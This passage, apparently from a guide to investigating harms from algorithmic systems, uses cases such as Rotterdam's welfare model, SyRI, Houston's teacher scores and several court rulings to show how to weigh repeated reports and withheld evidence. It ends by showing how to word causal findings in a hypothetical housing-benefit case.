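Age had the largest effect, and young people scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, while that age group made up about 7% of the city's recipients. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding irregularities than picking people at random.

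Lighthouse could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the city withheld the labels showing which people had broken the rules. The training data was also unrepresentative, since about half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% of a random sample of recipients. The rule-breaking included honest mistakes. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the results apply directly only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

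The study provides unusually good evidence of the model's output for types of people, and the city clearly acted on the ranking. But the study cannot show that the model caused a particular person's investigation, because Rotterdam also selected people at random and by theme, for example all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

The city had stopped using the model before the analysis appeared. Lighthouse says Rotterdam paused it in mid-2021, after government-backed auditors had criticised it. The Dutch government's algorithm register gives February 2022 as the end date, which may be when the pause became formal and permanent. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the exposé, wrongly crediting the journalists with ending its use. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, said its own tests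 had reached similar ones and began designing a replacement, but would not share the details. Lighthouse has since examined a simpler model in Amsterdam, which used 15 variables, none explicitly about gender or race.

### Checking where a claim came from

A contract for a system, or an official's remark that an agency has it, does not prove that anyone used it in a given case. It is also common to assume wrongly that a withdrawn system is no longer used. The Netherlands phased out a national fraud scorecard in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities were still using the same scoring method inside other software. Public registers can also omit systems that are in use. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010 carried a report that the Dutch benefits agency has used an unregistered algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay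 a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help.

An accurate leak can still mislead if it describes only one person's experience. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender and described himself as a "stamp of approval". His account is direct evidence about whether he checked the output, but it does not show how his colleagues worked. An investigator should look for a second person with their own access to the system, or for timestamps that would confirm the pace.

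Investigators can also mistake repetition for confirmation. In 2019, during their raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, US forces attacked a vehicle carrying three farm labourers home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi writes that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. If so, the first three causal questions each have a public answer, and there is good reason to think the attack would not have happened without Maven.

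But the account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book. Airwars, The Intercept, Bot Mutiny and an incident register kept by Bureau of AI all repeat it, and the register lists The Intercept as its only source. Barakat's interview with the broadcaster NPR is separate evidence of the attack, but he could not have known how the military found the vehicle. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

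Suppose an investigator initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75%, and four copies of that report leave it there. Four independent reports raise it to almost 99%, because the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1.

Repetition can also make a source look more official than it was. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here* states that the Defense Department announced that it had used AI in the February 2024 strikes, but the announcement appears to have been Moore's interview.

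Later reporting counts as confirmation if someone gathered new evidence. After explosions in the Somali town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025, al-Shabaab's own news agency said that a US and Somali attack had killed 12 civilians. An Antiwar.com article repeated that claim, along with a Somali outlet's figure of ten, and ScheerPost (2025) republished the article without adding anything. In June 2026, The Guardian (2026) published a detailed account of the morning from the ground in Jamaame. An investigator can count it as a further source on what happened there, but not on how the targets were chosen.

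## Drawing conclusions from withheld evidence and wording the finding

An investigator who has tried every other source may still face a company or government that refuses to answer. The refusal may be evidence, since people tend to hide what would hurt them, but companies also refuse out of habit, on a lawyer's advice, or because the law forbids them to answer.

A refusal is weaker evidence that a vendor is hiding something if vendors with nothing to hide often refuse too. Suppose an investigator thinks a vendor's records are equally likely to be damaging or harmless. If vendors with damaging records refuse 90% of requests and vendors with harmless records refuse 60%, a refusal raises the probability of damaging records only from 50% to 60%. If vendors with harmless records refuse just 10% of requests, a refusal raises that probability to 90%.

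An investigator can therefore learn more from a refusal by limiting the request so that few innocent reasons for refusing remain. A vendor may refuse to hand over its whole model because it fears its competitors, but it has fewer innocent reasons to stop a court-appointed expert from reading one man's score.

### Lost electronic evidence in US federal courts

Someone commits spoliation by destroying evidence, or failing to keep it, after a duty to preserve it has begun. A court may respond by drawing an adverse inference. Before December 2015, US federal courts disagreed about how much fault that inference required. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists five appeals courts that had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances.

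An amended rule of civil procedure, Rule 37(e), then set a stricter standard for electronic records. It applies when a party loses information it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as a payment of costs. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume this, or decide the whole case against the party only on a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that judges cannot use their inherent powers or state law to get around these limits.

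The intent requirement makes sense because someone who deliberately destroys a record probably thinks it is damaging, while someone careless may have lost a record that would have helped them. In *Borum v. Brentwood Village, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019), a community group called One DC was suing over a housing complex, and one of its employees deleted relevant files after the suit began. The defendants wanted the court to dismiss the group from the case. The judge did not find that the group had meant to deprive them of the files, and ordered it only to pay some of their fees and costs.

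In the housing benefit case, the vendor deletes requests after 30 days. *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2022) holds that deleting evidence is spoliation only if a duty to preserve it already exists, so if nobody had complained by then, the vendor probably did nothing wrong. If a preservation letter arrived on day 20 and an engineer forgot to switch off the deletion, a US federal court could order the vendor to make up for the harm to the man's case. The court could draw an adverse inference only if the vendor let the deletion run to get rid of the score.

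Even an adverse inference would answer only part of the causal question. A jury could presume that the lost score was above 80, but it would still need evidence that the officer acted on the score and that the man would otherwise have kept his benefit.

Rule 37(e) covers lost data, not data that a party still has and refuses to produce. When a party refuses, a judge can order it to produce the data and, if it disobeys, treat disputed facts as established. The trial judge in *Reynolds* did this before the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Public inquiries and journalists do not have to follow the rule, but they have the same reason to distinguish deliberate destruction from carelessness.

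### When only the state knows what happened

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian agents seized him at the border on 31 December 2003, held him in a hotel in Skopje and handed him over to the CIA, which flew him to a prison in Afghanistan. The Macedonian government denied it. The European Court of Human Rights decided his case, *El-Masri v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*, in 2012.

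The court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But when only the authorities know what happened, as when someone is injured in custody, it can require them to give a convincing explanation, and can draw unfavourable conclusions if they don't. El-Masri still had to produce evidence before the burden moved to the government, and he had a lot of it:

- Flight logs showed a Boeing jet landing in Skopje on the evening of 23 January 2004 and leaving for Baghdad and Kabul about three hours later.
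- The airport confirmed that the jet had arrived with no passengers and left with one.
- Tests on his hair indicated that he had spent time in South Asia and had gone without food for a long period.
- Geological records matched his memory of minor earthquakes during his detention.
- Another former detainee immediately recognised his sketches of the Afghan prison.

A former Macedonian interior minister also confirmed the detention and the handover. The court usually treats ministers' statements with caution because they tend to favour their own government, but it gives particular weight to admissions that reflect badly on the authorities.

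The judges held the government's silence against it only at that point. The government gave no convincing account of what had happened to El-Masri after the border, and did not produce the interior ministry documents that the former minister had mentioned. The judges found El-Masri's account proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Refusing to hand over evidence is harder to excuse when investigators have offered to keep it confidential. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had breached its duty to cooperate by withholding documents about a secret CIA prison, even though the court had offered to protect them. Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that the judges drew negative inferences from Poland's refusal.

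The same prisoner later brought *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* (2026) before the European Court of Human Rights. He could not give the court a direct account because the CIA's operations were secret and classification rules applied at Guantánamo, where he is on trial. His silence was therefore not evidence against him. The court instead used declassified documents, expert evidence and its own earlier finding that Lithuania had hosted a CIA prison. It found several violations but did not rule on his torture complaint, because a United Nations body had already examined it.

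This court decides whether states have violated a human rights treaty, not whether anyone is guilty of a crime or owes damages under national law. Its rule on the burden of proof comes largely from cases about custody and disappearances, so the family of someone killed in an air strike cannot assume that another court would apply it. An investigator can still take the same steps as the court, gathering independent evidence and asking for an explanation before giving any weight to silence.

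### The EU's Product Liability Directive

For some injuries, refusing to disclose evidence creates a legal presumption under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product. In an AI supply chain, the integrator would usually count as the product's manufacturer and the vendor as the maker of a component, and a court can hold both liable.

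Under Article 9, a claimant seeking compensation must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Only the defendant has this duty, so a claimant who sues only the integrator cannot use Article 9 to get the vendor's records.

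Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but sets out several presumptions:

| What the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that Article 9 required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
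| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the claimant could not prove, or both |

Suppose an app tells a diabetic man's pump to give him insulin, and he collapses from low blood sugar. He sues the app's maker, which refuses to hand over the dosing log. The court presumes that the app was defective. If the court accepts that the defect was a tendency to overdose, it also presumes that the defect caused the collapse, because low blood sugar is typical of too much insulin. The maker can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that the man overrode the app and chose the dose himself.

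A refusal to disclose does not directly create a presumption of causation. The claimant must still connect the damage to a particular type of defect, which may be difficult if the withheld log is the only record of what went wrong. The presumption for excessively difficult cases may help, but only if the claimant can show that a causal link is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover lost income on its own, so the man in the housing case could not use it to recover his benefit. He might have a claim if the eviction caused a diagnosed illness. The officer's approval would not reduce the integrator's liability if a software defect also caused the harm, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's act.

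The new rules apply only to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Courts may have to decide whether a major update to an older model makes it a new product. The new rules suggest that it does, since they restart the ten-year limit on claims after a substantial modification.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have gone further. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in fault-based claims and, under some conditions, presume that the fault had influenced the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer only financial loss or discrimination therefore depend mainly on national liability law and EU rules on data protection and equal treatment.

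### Two systems that outsiders could not check

Courts can also rule against a secret system without working out what it did. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to find people at higher risk of committing welfare or tax fraud. The government said SyRI used a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose its risk indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups sued, arguing that the system secretly profiled citizens and might use deep learning.

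The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check the government's description of SyRI because the government had given it no objectively verifiable information. The judges still accepted, for the purposes of the case, that SyRI did not use deep learning at that time, and they did not conclude that the hidden model was worse than described. They also agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim.

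The judges ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life because it did not provide enough safeguards for a system that nobody outside the government could verify. SyRI could use 17 categories of data, and a risk report could stay on file for two years without its subject knowing. The government had used the system only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and the judges could not tell whether the model had adequate protection against bias.

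The court did not find that SyRI had harmed any particular person. Two individuals had joined the lawsuit, but the court rejected their claims because they offered no evidence that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have had such evidence, since the government did not routinely tell people when it used their data.

Teachers in Houston knew that a system had scored them but could not check how. The school district used a statistical method, EVAAS, which estimated a teacher's effect on students by comparing the students' progress in tests with the state average. The district treated teachers who scored below -2 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret, even from the district.

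*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes several problems with challenging a teacher's score. The school district did not check the results it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite much more access to the code than any teacher had. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, so the school district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of all the scores.

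The judge let the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were related to how much teachers improved test results. The judge wrote that if secret algorithms prevented a fair hearing, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

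The district settled before trial, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

Neither court established that a system had produced a wrong result for a particular person. The claimants did not need to prove that, because they wanted to stop the government from using the systems. The teachers asked for an injunction, so a realistic threat to their jobs was enough.

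The man in the housing case could win in a similar way. A court might rule that the city's use of an unverifiable score was unlawful, cancel the suspension and order a fresh decision. That ruling would not establish that the system caused his eviction, because the city might have stopped his payment anyway under its rule on mismatched wages. A lawful system that anyone can inspect may also cause a wrongful suspension.

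### Who bears the cost of lawful secrecy

Vendors can object that it is unfair to count their silence against them if the law forbids them to disclose. They are right that the silence is not evidence of what their records contain, since vendors with harmless records must refuse as often as those with damaging ones. But someone still bears the loss when evidence is missing. If a court rejects every claim that the claimant cannot prove, the person harmed goes uncompensated because someone else wanted to keep the evidence secret.

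In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court divided the cost of a cancelled project between the government and its contractors, who had both agreed to work in secret. In 1988 the US Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for $4.8 billion. The Navy cancelled the project in 1991, when it was almost two years behind schedule, and demanded back about $1.35 billion. The contractors argued that the delays were excusable because the government had not shared what it already knew about stealth technology.

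Testing that argument would have exposed military secrets, and two witness interviews had already exposed some. A lower court thought that both sides could present a persuasive case, but that any ruling on the issue would be "a sham" because so many important facts were hidden. The court still held the contractors in default.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. It refused to let the government enforce its claim while secrecy blocked the defence, and left both sides with the money they had when the lawsuit began, an outcome it called the "option of last resort". The Navy did not recover the $1.35 billion, and the contractors, who had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, did not recover the difference. The justices reasoned that both sides must have accepted the risk of secrecy when they signed the contract, and that future contractors could allow for it when negotiating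 payments.

That reasoning does not apply to people who never agreed to the secrecy. Leaving the parties where they stood would deny an evicted man his home and a bereaved family compensation. In an American criminal case, the government would bear the consequences of its secrecy by dropping the prosecution, but in *Reynolds* the widows bore them.

The conclusions an investigator can draw from missing evidence depend on who wants it kept secret. Suppose a family sues a company whose software helped to plan an air strike. The company wants to produce the software's activity log, which it believes will clear it, but the government forbids this. The missing log is not evidence against the company. The company's offer to produce it counts only slightly in its favour, because a company can safely offer records that it knows the government will block.

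If the family sues the government too, the reasoning in *El-Masri* would support making the government explain the strike or accept unfavourable conclusions, because it controls the log and chose to withhold it. If the family can sue only the company, the court has no good option, because it must either make the company pay for a decision the company opposed or leave the loss with the family. The EU's directive has no explicit exception for this situation, so a judge would have to decide whether the log was at the company's disposal and whether disclosure was proportionate.

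A vendor and a government can agree in advance that the government will compensate victims if it blocks evidence they need. The victims can't negotiate that contract, so they depend on a legislature or on the two parties to include them.

### How to word a finding

An investigator who has no power to award compensation still has to word the conclusion fairly. It is best to answer the four causal questions separately, because a single sentence about the cause can hide how the system performed, as the NTSB's probable-cause statement did in the Uber case. Each answer needs a confidence level, and readers need to know what it means. An investigator could use these four:

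- **Established:** the records leave no serious doubt.
- **Probable:** the likelihood is at least 66%, the ATSB's threshold.
- **More likely than not:** the likelihood is above 50% but below 66%.
- **Undetermined:** the available evidence does not support an answer either way.

If files are missing, the investigator should state whether the conclusion would still hold if they contained the evidence most damaging to it. The investigator should also list each record requested, who refused to provide it and on what grounds, and name the evidence that could change the conclusion.

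Suppose the investigation of the housing case ends with this evidence. The integrator's log shows that its service sent the man's claim to the vendor's model on 9 March. The vendor deleted the score on 8 April but kept the March version of the model. In re-runs, that version usually scored his claim above 80 with the other man's wages on file, and rarely did without them. The city's screen records show that an officer opened the score and suspended the payment 40 seconds later, but they don't show what the score was. The file contains no tip-off. The landlord's eviction notice cites rent arrears that began when the benefit stopped.

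| Question | Answer | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system used in this case? | Yes, on 9 March | Established | Proof that the log is wrong |
| What did it output? | A score above 80, mainly because of another man's wages | Probable | A surviving copy of the score |
| Did anyone act on the output? | An officer suspended the payment because of the score | Probable | A tip-off, or a decision recorded before the officer opened the score |
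| Would the harm have happened without it? | Unknown | Undetermined | Files showing how officers treated similar claims that the model had not flagged |

The wrong wage record needs a separate answer. Without that record, the man would probably have kept his benefit, because the model would usually have given him a low score and the rule on mismatched wages would not have applied.

The list of missing records would have three entries:

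| Record | Holder's response | What the investigator concludes from it |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The vendor deleted it under its 30-day rule, two months before anyone asked | Nothing about the score |
| The city's review of the suspension | The city withheld it as legal advice | Nothing about its contents |
| Files on similar claims that the model had not flagged | The city cited privacy and refused to supply copies without names | The city's refusal is the main reason the fourth question remains open |

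An adverse inference from the city's last refusal would not establish whether the man lost his benefit because of the model's score, since the withheld files could embarrass the city in opposite ways. They might show that officers rarely suspended such claims without a flag, which would suggest that the score made the difference. They might instead show that officers suspended almost everyone with mismatched wages, which would make the city look harsh but suggest that the man would have lost his benefit anyway.

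A campaign group might summarise the case as "The vendor's AI falsely accused an innocent man of fraud and made him homeless." That is overstated. The model scored the risk of undeclared income and did not accuse him of fraud, and the summary leaves out the wrong wage record and the officer. It also treats the undetermined answer as a yes. A more accurate version would be:

> The vendor's model probably gave the man a high risk score because the city's file contained another man's wages. An officer probably relied on that score to suspend the man's housing benefit, and his landlord evicted him over the unpaid rent. Investigators could not determine whether the officer would have suspended the benefit without the score.

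The city might prefer "The system worked as designed, an officer made the final decision, and there is no evidence that AI caused the suspension." The first two claims may be true. The third is evasive, because the re-runs and the screen records are evidence, even though they do not settle the matter, and the city withheld the files that might. An honest version would be:

> The model worked as designed, but the wage record it was given was wrong. An officer made the final decision, probably because of the model's score. The city refused to release files that could show whether officers would have made the same decision without the score, even after investigators offered to accept copies without names. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out that the model changed the decision.
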